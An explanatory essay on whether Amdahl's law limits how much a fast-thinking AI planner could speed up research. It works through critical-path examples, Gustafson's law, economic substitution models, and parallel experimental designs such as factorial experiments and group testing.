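# Can a fast-thinking planner avoid slow steps by choosing a different plan?

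## Amdahl's law and the case for a limit on fast minds

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part originally took. Engineers first used the rule to argue about computers with many processors, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it to argue about minds. They point out that an AI may come to think thousands of times faster than a person, but cells will still divide at their usual rate, parcels will still take days to arrive, and committees will still meet once a month. On that view, the AI would finish most real projects only a few times faster than people do. Others reply that a mind with so much time to think would look for a different way to do the project.

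### The arithmetic

Take a job that lasts 100 days, of which 60 go on thinking and 40 on waiting. The speed-up of a job is the time it took before divided by the time it takes now. If the thinking goes twice as fast it fills 30 days, the job lasts 70, and the speed-up is 100/70, or about 1.4. In general, if a share f of the time goes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

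As s grows, f/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Here f is 0.6, so the limit is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking takes | Waiting takes | Speed-up of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 days | 40 days | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 30 days | 40 days | 1.43 |
| 10 times faster | 6 days | 40 days | 2.17 |
| 100 times faster | 14 hours | 40 days | 2.46 |
| 10,000 times faster | 9 minutes | 40 days | just under 2.5 |

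Nearly all of the time saved comes from the first increases in thinking speed. The first doubling saves 30 days, while going from 100 to 10,000 times the original speed saves about 14 hours.

Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, made the argument at a conference in Atlantic City in 1967, against people who held that large advances in computing could come only from joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions executed by real programs were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to have to happen in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave 20% of the work in sequence and limit the speedup to five times, while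 cutting it to a third would leave 13% and limit the speedup to a little over seven times. He concluded that many processors could never deliver more than five to seven times the sequential rate.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988) writes out the formula in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, then reports results that seem to break it. On a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs ran more than 1,000 times faster than on one processor, although between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work was serial (it had to be done one step after another). For those serial shares, the formula allows a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's team got larger speed-ups because they let the problem grow with the machine. Scientists with more processors run a finer simulation in the same time, and processors can share nearly all of the extra work. Gustafson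 therefore measured how much more the machine could do in a fixed time, whereas Amdahl had asked how much sooner it could finish a fixed task. Amdahl's limit still applies to someone who wants one particular result sooner.

Gustafson did not dispute the arithmetic of Amdahl's law. But the share of work that can't be sped up is an estimate based on how people happen to do the work, and it can go out of date. Amdahl knew this about his own field. He wrote that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in single computers, though it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

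### The critical path

In the 100-day job, the thinking and the waiting happen one after the other. In most projects some steps overlap, so the time saved depends on which steps get faster. James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed the standard method for analyzing such projects in 1957 for the chemical company DuPont. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) distinguishes planning, which is stating which jobs must happen and in what order, from scheduling, which is putting dates on them. Managers had been doing both at once. A plan in this sense is a set of steps that reaches a goal, together with their required order.

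Suppose a team wants to know whether a new enzyme works, and its plan has five steps.

- **A.** Design the gene for the enzyme. 20 days of thinking; nothing has to come first.
- **B.** A supplier makes the DNA and ships it. 15 days of waiting, after A.
- **C.** Cells carrying the DNA grow, and instruments record what the enzyme does. 25 days of waiting, after B.
- **D.** Write the software that will process the recordings. 30 days of thinking, after A.
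- **E.** Analyse the recordings and settle the answer. 40 days of thinking, after both C and D.

Two chains run from start to finish. A, B, C, E takes 20 + 15 + 25 + 40 = 100 days, and A, D, E takes 20 + 30 + 40 = 90. The project cannot end before its longest chain does, so it takes 100 days, and A, B, C, E is its critical path. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, also defines the critical path as the path of longest duration, which determines the earliest date a programme can finish.

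If someone writes the software in 3 days instead of 30, the project still takes 100 days, because the finished program sits unused until the cells have grown. Step D already had ten days to spare, which Kelley and Walker call float, and shortening it only adds more. Shortening B helps up to a point. If the supplier delivers in one day instead of 15, the chain through the laboratory falls to 86 days, but the chain through the software, at its original 90 days, is then the longest, so the project is only 10 days shorter. Kelley and Walker observed that, in general, more and more jobs become critical as a project gets shorter.

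In their first full test, a plan for building a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 deliveries and design items, the calculation identified seven deliveries as critical, three of which DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed. The test ran alongside the real project without guiding it, so it is evidence about the plan's structure, not about construction speed.

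The five steps of the enzyme project take 90 days of thinking and 40 of waiting, but the team writes its software while the cells grow, so only 60 of the thinking days lie on the critical path. The critical path therefore has the same totals as the 100-day job, and f has to be calculated from those totals. If all the thinking took no time, B and C would remain and the project would last 40 days, so the ceiling is 100/40, or 2.5. Dividing the full 130 days of work by 40 gives 3.25, which would be the ceiling for a team that did the steps one at a time.

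B and C are slow steps, so they take the same time however fast the planner thinks. E also cannot start until C has ended, because it analyzes the recordings made during C. This is a serial dependence.

### From processors to minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the extreme case of fast thinking, a "speed superintelligence" that does what a human mind does but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain that runs on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan's blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* reprints the passage.

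Bostrom then describes how such a mind would see a friend drop a teacup. The cup would seem to sink towards the carpet for several hours, long enough for the fast mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-metre drop would actually seem to take about an hour and a quarter.) Thinking faster does not speed up the cup's fall or the replacement's delivery. If delivery takes two days, the fast mind waits for what feels like 55 years.

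In the enzyme example, the 60 days of thinking on the critical path take nine minutes at 10,000 times human speed. The 40 days of waiting still take 40 days, which the fast mind experiences as about 1,100 years.

Applying Amdahl's law to fast minds reverses his argument in one respect. The slow part for him was computation that had to run one instruction at a time, and he wanted engineers to speed it up by building a faster single processor. A fast mind already provides that speed, so the slow part is now the world outside the mind, and 1 − f is the share of time spent waiting for it to respond.

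The size of that share depends on the field. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy sorts the bottlenecks in a science into five kinds: insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. He expects AI to relieve mainly the first two. In pure mathematics he puts those at perhaps 90% of the bottleneck, which allows at most a tenfold speed-up. In commercial aviation he puts the part AI can address at perhaps 30%, which allows a speed-up of about 1.4 times, because people must still build prototypes, fly thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and replace the fleets. These shares are his guesses, offered as an aid to thinking, and he says they might change once AI passes some threshold.

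For mathematics the guess may already be too low. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems, and an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The search and most of the checking in such work happen inside a computer, without waiting for cells to grow or deliveries to arrive. Even so, DeBardeleben finds that formal checking, independent review and correction have become the bottleneck.

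DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that machines come to outdo people in quality, speed and cost at almost all the scientific work that can be done on a computer, and asks what would then slow science down. Part of the answer is access to the physical world. Accelerators have limited beam time and telescopes have observing schedules. A model can write a detailed answer in seconds, while the measurements to support it may take weeks. He considers the objection that capable machines should also make it easier to choose experiments and check results, since both consist largely of reasoning. He accepts this but argues that a limit remains where a task needs something that no inference can supply: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." This is the most careful statement of the case for a limit, because it rests only on steps that bring in new information from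 outside or need an institution's authority, and does not assume that everything now slow will stay slow.

### Faster, better and more

"More intelligence" can mean any of three different changes. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises how he distinguished them. A speed superintelligence thinks the same thoughts faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

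Adding thinkers is the closest match to adding processors in Amdahl's original argument, and it helps where the work can be divided. The reading-group post gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, provided the pages load quickly enough, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, models this limit with a form of Amdahl's law. It assumes that the unfamiliar part of a task needs human thought that cannot be divided, so adding agents does not speed up that part. Extra agents can still handle more routine problems in the same time, which is Gustafson's point. The paper's simulations show what follows from the assumption but do not test it.

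In the enzyme project, adding thinkers speeds up the analysis in step E only as far as the work can be divided, and they still have to wait for the cells. A faster thinker also has to wait for the cells, but can speed up the analysis even where it can't be divided. The ceiling of 2.5 applies to a faster thinker who has the same thoughts in the same order, in less time.

The ceiling does not apply to better thinking. A better scientist might design an experiment that needs fewer days of growth, or notice that someone has already published the answer. Either would change the list of steps from A to E rather than speed up a step in it, and we can't apply the formula until someone writes down the new list. Faster and better thinking are also less distinct than the three labels suggest. Bostrom argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, and a mind with 1,100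 years of its own time to fill while it waits for cells to grow could spend some of them finding a better experiment.

The conclusion therefore depends on what the calculation holds fixed. In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) lists a fixed division between serial and parallel work among the assumptions of the classical formula. The argument about fast minds holds the plan fixed. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) do so openly. They estimate that future AI could speed up the cognitive tasks of biomedical research by as much as 100 times and the physical tasks by as much as 25 times, but they expect irreducible biological steps, among other things, to keep the overall speedup well below that. Their estimates assume current research methods and leave out the possibility that simulations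 could replace biological experiments, which they consider too hard to predict.

That is a reasonable restriction for a forecast of the next few years. It yields a fixed-plan limit, the greatest speed-up available while the plan stays the same. A fixed-plan limit of 2.5 does not show that 40 days is the shortest time in which anybody could learn whether the enzyme works. Fifteen of those days are spent waiting for a delivery of DNA, which a laboratory that made its own could avoid. The 25 days of growing cells look harder to avoid. The writer Kevin Kelly, who coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone can solve such problems, would expect them to stay. Amdahl's law takes the 40 days as given, so it cannot show whether the goal requires them or only this plan does.

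## The reply that a planner can change the plan

The reply to the argument for a limit has five premises. It starts from the fact that somebody chose the plan that makes the enzyme team wait 40 days and could have chosen another.

1. Amdahl's law computes its limit for a fixed division of the work into parts that get faster and parts that do not.
2. People chose the existing plans, and thinking is slow and costly for people.
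3. Other plans reach the same goal with more thinking and less waiting.
4. A planner that thinks fast can find some of these plans.
5. It can also carry them out.

If all five premises are true, the planner's speed-up can exceed the fixed-plan limit through replanning, which means choosing a different plan for the same goal because thinking has become faster or takes fewer resources. The conclusion doesn't specify by how much, which depends on the last three premises.

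### Why the limit belongs to the plan

The first premise holds because the formula takes the list of steps as given and has no term for removing one. This suited Amdahl's subject, because a processor runs the program it is given. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report on how quickly an AI might improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) contrasts an agent that has goals with a nuclear reactor. If an operator pushes a neutron-absorbing rod into a pile of uranium bricks, the reaction slows, and the bricks do not push the rod out or rearrange themselves around it. An agent with goals does rearrange its activities around an obstacle, as economists routinely assume.

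Amdahl observed the share of housekeeping and also guessed how far a better design could shrink it. People who apply his law to fast minds often leave out that guess. A forecaster could try to include replanning in f by counting as "thinking" all the waiting that a better plan would avoid. But f would then depend on how fast the planner thinks, and nobody could estimate it from a record of how people work now.

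The second premise is that a laboratory can choose the best plan for its researchers and still have rejected the plan that a faster thinker should follow. Suppose a researcher could save one day of waiting by spending two more days on calculations. A person should reject this plan, because the project would end a day later. A mind that thinks ten times faster would do the calculations in under five hours and save most of a day.

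There is some evidence that plans do save thinking time. Benjamin Jones (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that, according to official sources for the US and other rich countries, labour takes about two thirds of research spending, though that includes people who run equipment as well as people who design experiments. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that the speed of the researchers' thinking limits the pace of the work. He adds that nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments while slow brains would still delay the work. The nightly closing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because cells keep growing in an incubator after everyone has gone home.

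Yudkowsky makes exceptions for astronomy and high-energy physics, where operators schedule every minute of the apparatus. He expects that doubling the speed of all astronomers would leave them twice as frustrated about telescope time. When an instrument is that scarce, people already think hard to save even a little of its time, so they have probably found the easy savings. The second premise is strongest for ordinary laboratory work, where a week of a researcher's time costs more than a week of freezer use.

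### Three plans for one goal

Suppose three plans reach the same goal, and in each the thinking and the waiting don't overlap. Plan A is the 100-day job, with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting. Plan B needs 1,000 days of thinking and 5 of waiting, and plan C needs 20,000 days of thinking and 1 of waiting. At human speed, A takes 100 days, B nearly three years and C about 55 years, so a person picks A.

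If thinking goes s times faster, A takes 60/s + 40 days, B takes 1,000/s + 5 and C takes 20,000/s + 1. A and B take equally long when 940/s = 35, so B becomes the faster plan once s passes about 27. B and C take equally long when 19,000/s = 4, so C becomes the fastest once s passes 4,750.

| Speed of thinking | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 days | 1,005 days | 20,001 days | 1 (A) |
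| 10 times faster | 46 days | 105 days | 2,001 days | 2.2 (A) |
| 100 times faster | 40.6 days | 15 days | 201 days | 6.7 (B) |
| 1,000 times faster | 40.06 days | 6 days | 21 days | 16.7 (B) |
| 10,000 times faster | 40.01 days | 5.1 days | 3 days | 33.3 (C) |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 40 days | 5 days | 1.02 days | 98 (C) |

At 1,000 times human speed, the planner follows B and finishes in six days. This is a speed-up of 16.7, compared with a limit of 2.5 for a fixed plan. Extra speed also remains useful for longer when the planner can switch plans. Going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed saves 12 days with all three plans available, compared with 14 hours with plan A alone.

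Each switching point is the number of days of thinking that a change of plan adds for each day of waiting it removes. Moving from A to B adds 940 days of thinking and removes 35 days of waiting, or about 27 days of thinking for each day of waiting. Moving from B to C adds 4,750 days of thinking for each further day of waiting removed. A switch saves time when the planner's speed, as a multiple of a person's, is greater than this number. A mind ten times faster than a person gains nothing from the choice of plans, because 10 is less than 27, so the argument from Amdahl's law is exactly right for that mind.

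However fast it thinks, the planner still waits 40 days under plan A, 5 under B and 1 under C, so the ceilings on its speedup are 2.5, 20 and 100. Each ceiling is 100 days divided by the waiting time, because the job took 100 days before. Dividing C's 20,001 days at human speed by its one day of waiting would give a ceiling of 20,001, but no person would have followed C.

One day is the time floor of this menu, the shortest time in which any available plan can reach the goal however fast the planner thinks. For any menu the greatest possible speed-up is

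time the job took before / shortest waiting in any plan

In this example, replanning raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 100, but only a plan with no waiting would remove it. The numbers are invented, and less favorable ones would give a much smaller gain. If the best alternative to A still needed 30 days of waiting, the ceiling would rise only to 3.3.

### What would make the other premises false

The third premise fails if there is an unavoidable step, meaning a slow step that appears at its full length in every plan that reaches the goal. Whether one exists can depend on how the goal is stated. A team that wants to know how many patients are alive five years after a treatment has to wait five years, but a team that wants to know whether the treatment is worth developing might not have to. The premise also fails where more thinking can't help because the necessary data doesn't exist, which is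 DeBardeleben's point about measurements that nobody has made.

Yudkowsky answers that existing measurements contain far more information than people have extracted from them. He asks readers to picture a fast-thinking civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, working through every bit of data it already has and planning the quickest route to faster ways of acting. He argues by analogy and does not measure how much unused information there is. He and Nate Soares return to the objection about experiments in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

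A weak version of the premise is easy to satisfy, because avoiding just one of the 40 days of waiting with little extra thought raises the ceiling to 100/39, just above 2.5. A critic who defends the fixed-plan limit as a true limit therefore has to show that every day of waiting in the plan is unavoidable. If the enzyme team makes its own DNA, 25 days of waiting remain and the ceiling is 4. A defender who wants a speed-up of 20 has to show that 35 of the 40 days are avoidable.

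The fourth premise can fail even when a better plan exists, because finding the plan also takes work. Suppose the planner has to spend 10,000 days of thinking to find B. At 1,000 times human speed that adds ten days, so the job takes 16 days instead of six and the speed-up falls from 16.7 to 6.25. The thinking needed to find a plan could also rise steeply as plans get better. Yudkowsky considers, but does not accept, an argument of this kind, that most search problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. In the three-plan example, the first switch takes 27 days of thinking for each day of waiting it removes, and the second takes 4,750. If the next switch took millions, the planner would in practice have no better plan to switch to.

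Recognising a good plan may be harder than thinking of one. B might replace most of the growing of cells with a calculation that sometimes gives a wrong answer. If the planner can tell when this happens, it loses little time by trying B first. At 1,000 times human speed, a failed attempt takes six days, after which the planner can still follow A, so trying B first is quicker on average unless B fails more than 85% of the time. But if a wrong answer looks just like a right one, the planner needs an independent check, and the quickest check may be to grow the cells, in which case B saves no time. So the fourth premise is safest in fields like mathematics, where a planner can check an answer by thinking.

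The fifth premise fails if B needs something the planner doesn't have, such as a machine, money or a permit. Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own view. He argues that once slow instruments hold everything back, a sensible investor will put most of their money into faster ones. He then grants that building instruments takes a long time compared with rewriting an algorithm, so progress could stay slow even with that investment.

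The delay matters most for the first job. Suppose B needs a machine that takes 60 days to build. A planner at 1,000 times human speed would then need 66 days to test its first enzyme with B, compared with 40 days with A. Testing two enzymes one after the other would take 72 days with B and 80 with A. A can therefore be faster for a single urgent project even if B is faster over a decade of similar projects.

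### Why Gustafson's answer is a different one

Gustafson's answer to Amdahl also works by dropping an assumption, but he dropped a different one: he let the problem grow with the machine and kept the running time constant. Gustafson gives a formula for this case. If serial work fills a share s′ of the time on a machine with N processors, and parallel work fills the remaining share p′, the machine does

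s′ + p′ × N

times as much work as one processor would do in the same time. This scaled speed-up, a formula he credits to his colleague E. Barsis, grows in a straight line as N grows and never flattens. It agrees with the speed-ups that his team measured.

In the 100-day job, a planner at 1,000 times human speed that follows Gustafson's advice keeps plan A and the deadline. It waits for 40 days and spends the other 60 doing thinking that would take a person 60,000 days. The scaled speed-up is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1,000, or about 600. The team gets a far more thorough analysis of its enzyme, but still on day 100, whereas a planner that switches to plan B answers the original question on day six.

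Both planners use their speed to do much more thinking, but for different purposes. Gustafson found that the serial parts of his programs, such as start-up, loading, and input and output, stayed the same as the problem grew, and he did not need them to shrink. Replanning uses the extra thinking to cut the waiting from 40 days to five.

Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 600 for the enlarged job, which would take a person 60,040 days. The 40 days of waiting are about 0.07% of that total, and the rest is done 1,000 times faster. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that their supporters' dispute rested on a misunderstanding of both.

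An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's distinguishes the two responses. A programmer can add more parallel work, either more of the same kind, as Gustafson did, or new features. A programmer can also replan by reducing the serial part itself, for example by pipelining, in which successive items pass through overlapping stages.

### Substitution in the short run and the long run

Economists have studied the same question for other pairs of inputs, mostly capital and labour. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a producer shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to waiting and the planner then uses 1% more thinking for each day of waiting, the elasticity is one. If the planner cannot change the proportions at all, the elasticity is zero and Amdahl's law applies exactly.

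If the elasticity is below one, a planner does more thinking as thinking gets faster, but not enough more to keep thinking's share of the total time from shrinking. Waiting eventually takes up nearly all the time, and the speed-up approaches a limit. With an elasticity of one, the shares stay constant and the speed-up has no limit. In the 100-day job, where thinking takes 60% of the time, a mind 1,000 times faster would then finish about 63 times sooner, and an even faster mind would finish sooner than that.

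The elasticity depends on what the producer has time to change. In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Charles Jones (2003) proposes that the elasticity between capital and labour is below one in the short run and exactly one in the long run. He treats a production technique as an idea suited to a particular mix of inputs. A firm that changes its mix but keeps its technique gets poor results, but in time it can discover a technique that suits the new mix. In the related "putty-clay" models, a firm can choose any ratio of workers to machinery before it builds a machine but cannot change the ratio afterwards.

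The idea goes back to Hendrik Houthakker in the 1950s. He considered an economy in which each firm needs fixed amounts of capital and labour per unit of output and cannot substitute one for the other. If these requirements follow a Pareto distribution across firms, in which most values are small and a few are very large, total output behaves as though capital and labour were substitutes, each with a constant share of income. The flexibility comes entirely from using a different mix of firms.

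Charles Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, applies the argument to a single firm that chooses among the techniques it has discovered. He calls the output from one technique the local production function and the best output from any technique the global one. In these terms, plan A alone is local, and the choice among A, B and C is global. He proves that if a firm draws its ideas from Pareto distributions, the global elasticity is one, however rigid the individual techniques are. He checked this in 1,000 simulation runs, each with about 500 ideas and an elasticity of one half within each technique. Across the runs, output per worker rose with capital per worker to the power 0.325, where the theory predicted one third.

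The simulation confirms the mathematics, but it can't show that real ideas follow a Pareto distribution. Jones illustrates this assumption with heights and incomes. If the tallest person found so far is 6 feet 6, the next person to beat that record is unlikely to be more than 5% taller, and the chance falls as the record rises. With incomes, the chance that a new record exceeds the old one by more than 5% stays about the same however high the old one is. Jones's result requires good ideas to be like incomes. Some studies of patents and citations support this, and others cannot distinguish the Pareto distribution from similar ones. According to *A new class of production functions*, a later paper that generalises the model, even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the result.

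Plans that save waiting may well be more like heights. If finding a plan with a tenth of the record waiting time were about as likely at 40 minutes as at 40 days, there would be no time floor. An unavoidable step rules that out, since no plan can wait for less time than the step takes. The three-plan menu allows a great deal of substitution between speeds of 27 and 4,750, but after the switch to C the elasticity is zero again because no other plan is left.

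Even so, the economists' result explains why a limit measured in the short run may understate what is possible later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, relies on the same distinction in *Machines of Loving Grace* when he writes that intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors" over time. A fast mind could also reach the long run sooner, since part of the delay is the time people need to discover new techniques. The rest is the time needed to replace equipment, which faster thinking shortens much less.

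### How strong the bottlenecks in research are

Benjamin Jones's paper applies this reasoning to AI in research. He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and computes the rate of progress as an average of how well each task goes. A parameter θ sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary mean, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and at θ = −1 the harmonic mean, which stays close to the weakest results. In Jones's example, two equally important tasks both start at 1. If one improves without limit, the geometric mean also rises without limit, while the harmonic mean never passes 2. The more negative θ is, the stronger the bottlenecks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ).

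Jones then supposes that machines become λ times better at the tasks they already do, while the research budget stays the same. If machines account for a share x of spending, progress speeds up by

((1 − x) + x × λ^(−b))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

When b = 1, this is Amdahl's law with x in place of f and λ in place of s. As λ grows without limit, the speed-up approaches (1 − x)^(−1/b), so whenever θ is below zero, the speed-up is limited even with infinitely capable machines. Jones sets x to one third. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the 100-day job, with days in place of dollars and thinking as 60% of the total.

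| Strength of bottlenecks | Elasticity | Ceiling with a one-third share | Ceiling for the 100-day job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| θ = −1 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| θ = −1/2 | 2/3 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| θ = 0 | 1 | none | none |

Benjamin Jones identifies Amdahl's law with θ = −1, because the law combines the speeds of the parts as a weighted harmonic mean. Yet his ceiling at θ = −1 is 2.25, while Amdahl's law gives 1.5 when one third of the work is sped up. His ceiling is higher because his laboratory can move its budget. When machines make some tasks nearly free, it spends the money on the tasks that are still slow, whereas Amdahl's formula leaves the slow part unchanged. So a mild form of replanning, which keeps the same tasks but shifts effort between them, raises the ceiling by half.

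The ceiling falls again if AI does only some of the machine tasks. Much laboratory equipment, such as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, does not improve when software does. If AI does half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

Much larger gains come from widening the range of tasks that machines can do. With θ = −1 and infinitely capable machines, taking over a quarter of the tasks that people now do speeds up progress at most fourfold, taking over half speeds it up at most ninefold, and taking over 90% at most 225-fold. Jones concludes that the share of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them. He expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics.

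In this model, replanning changes the share of tasks that a machine can do by thinking. A planner raises that share when it finds a way to calculate the result of an experiment that previously required a laboratory. Jones's figures therefore support the reply as well as the limit. They imply that a fast thinker gains far more from removing slow tasks than from speeding up its own, but they cannot show how many slow tasks can be removed.

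His evidence on θ is less favourable to the reply. He cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. The study compared teams of different people, not machines of different ability, and the teams used the methods of their time. Its estimates are therefore closer to the short run than to what might happen after a wholesale change of methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discuss estimates for AI research itself.

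His historical example covers a longer period. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Economists have had decades to reorganise their work around fast arithmetic, and they now run analyses that nobody would have planned before, but economic understanding has not advanced at anything like that rate. Arithmetic is only one of the tasks in economics, though, and a fast mind would also choose questions and read results faster.

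In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that if predicting the structure of proteins turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, was liable to follow very soon. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that won its creators a Nobel Prize, can now do much of that prediction by computation. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, but this does not refute Yudkowsky's scenario, which also needs a planner that can design new proteins and find uses for them. Jones cites AlphaFold to illustrate his claim that a radical gain at one important task does little by itself to speed up drug design.

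## Running slow steps at the same time

A planner can reduce waiting without skipping any slow steps by running some of them at the same time. The enzyme team waits 15 days for its DNA and then 25 days for its cells. If the two steps overlapped completely, the critical path would contain 25 days of waiting instead of 40, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 2.5 to 4.

Whether two steps can overlap depends on why one follows the other. Sometimes the later step needs something the earlier one makes. Cells can't take up DNA that hasn't arrived, for example. In other cases the later step could begin immediately, but the planner waits because whether to do it, or which version to do, depends on the earlier result. Both are serial dependences, but a planner with money to spare can often remove the wait when only information is missing.

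### Four ways to overlap

The simplest way is to find steps, or parts of steps, that don't depend on each other. Suppose the team spends the first 10 of step C's 25 days growing a stock of ordinary cells, before adding the DNA. It can do that while it waits for the delivery, which cuts the waiting to 30 days and raises the ceiling to 3.3. The team needs enough incubators and people to do both at once, and someone has to notice that step C can be split.

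A team can also start a later step before the earlier one has finished. Suppose an enzyme that works must then pass a 20-day test of how well it survives heat. Most teams would wait for the result of C before paying for the heat test, so the two steps would take 45 days. A team that starts the heat test at the same time as C, using a second batch of cells, finishes both in 25 days. If only three enzymes in ten work, it pays for more than three heat tests for each one it uses. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines accepted this kind of loss when they overlapped their trials. Starting early must also not cause harm that the missing result would have prevented, so it is harder to justify with patients than with dishes of cells.

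Sometimes an earlier result determines which of several steps comes next. If it determines which of three improved genes the team needs, the team can order all three on the first day and keep them in a freezer. The right gene is then already there when the result arrives, so the team doesn't have to wait 15 days for delivery. This works only if the team can list the possible results beforehand, the list is short, and whatever the team prepares will keep until it is needed. If the result is one that nobody thought of, the team still has to wait for a full delivery.

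One experiment can answer several questions. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s for factorial designs, in which the experimenter varies several conditions together and tries every combination. For example, testing temperature, acidity and salt, each at a high and a low setting, takes eight dishes, which can all grow at once. Every dish helps to answer all three questions, since four dishes are hot and four cold, four are acid and four not, and so on. A team that changed one condition at a time would need 16 dishes for equally precise comparisons, and three rounds of growth if it settled each condition before trying the next. It could also miss a case where the best temperature depends on the acidity. But the number of combinations doubles with each added condition, so ten conditions need 1,024 dishes. Running only a fraction of the combinations takes fewer dishes but makes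 some joint effects impossible to tell apart.

Group testing saves even more where it applies. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 for screening US Army recruits for syphilis: the laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture once. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A technician can find it by testing half the samples together, then half of the suspect half, and so on, which takes ten rounds of one test each. Alternatively, the technician can number the samples in ten-digit binary and make ten mixtures, the first containing every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. These ten tests can run at the same time, and their results give the contaminated sample's number, with a positive result for each 1 and a negative for each 0. This method would fail with two contaminated samples because their patterns would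 overlap.

### The price of serial dependence

Group testing is unusually cheap. A search for a threshold shows a more common case.

A laboratory wants to find the highest of a million possible doses of a substance that cells survive. Cells survive every dose up to that threshold and die above it. With one test per round, the laboratory tests the middle remaining dose each time, which rules out half the candidates, so it needs 20 rounds. With 99 tests run at the same time in each round, it can space the doses evenly and split the candidates into 100 groups, so it needs three rounds. With 999 tests per round, it needs two.

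| Tests per round | Rounds | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Testing k doses in a round divides the candidates into k + 1 groups, and the threshold may lie in the largest. Whichever doses are chosen, the guaranteed speed-up over testing one dose a round is therefore at most about the base-2 logarithm of k + 1. Doubling the number of doses tested per round adds only about one to that limit.

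Finding a contaminated sample among a million would take 20 mixtures in a single round, while finding the threshold in a single round would take nearly a million tests. A technician can put any samples into a mixture, so each mixture can show one binary digit of the contaminated sample's number without depending on the results of the others. Finding the threshold takes more tests because a dose test shows only whether the threshold lies above one particular value, and the best value to test depends on earlier results.

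The cost grows faster still when each result changes what the next test even is. Consider ten yes-or-no tests in a row, each designed in the light of all the results so far. The first test needs one set-up. The next needs two, one for each possible result, then four, then eight. To run all ten at once the planner needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 set-ups, of which only ten will turn out to matter. It can also look only a few tests ahead:

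| Tests covered in one round | Set-ups per round | Rounds | Set-ups in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the time from ten rounds to five is cheap, with five extra set-ups. Going from two rounds to one takes 961 more.

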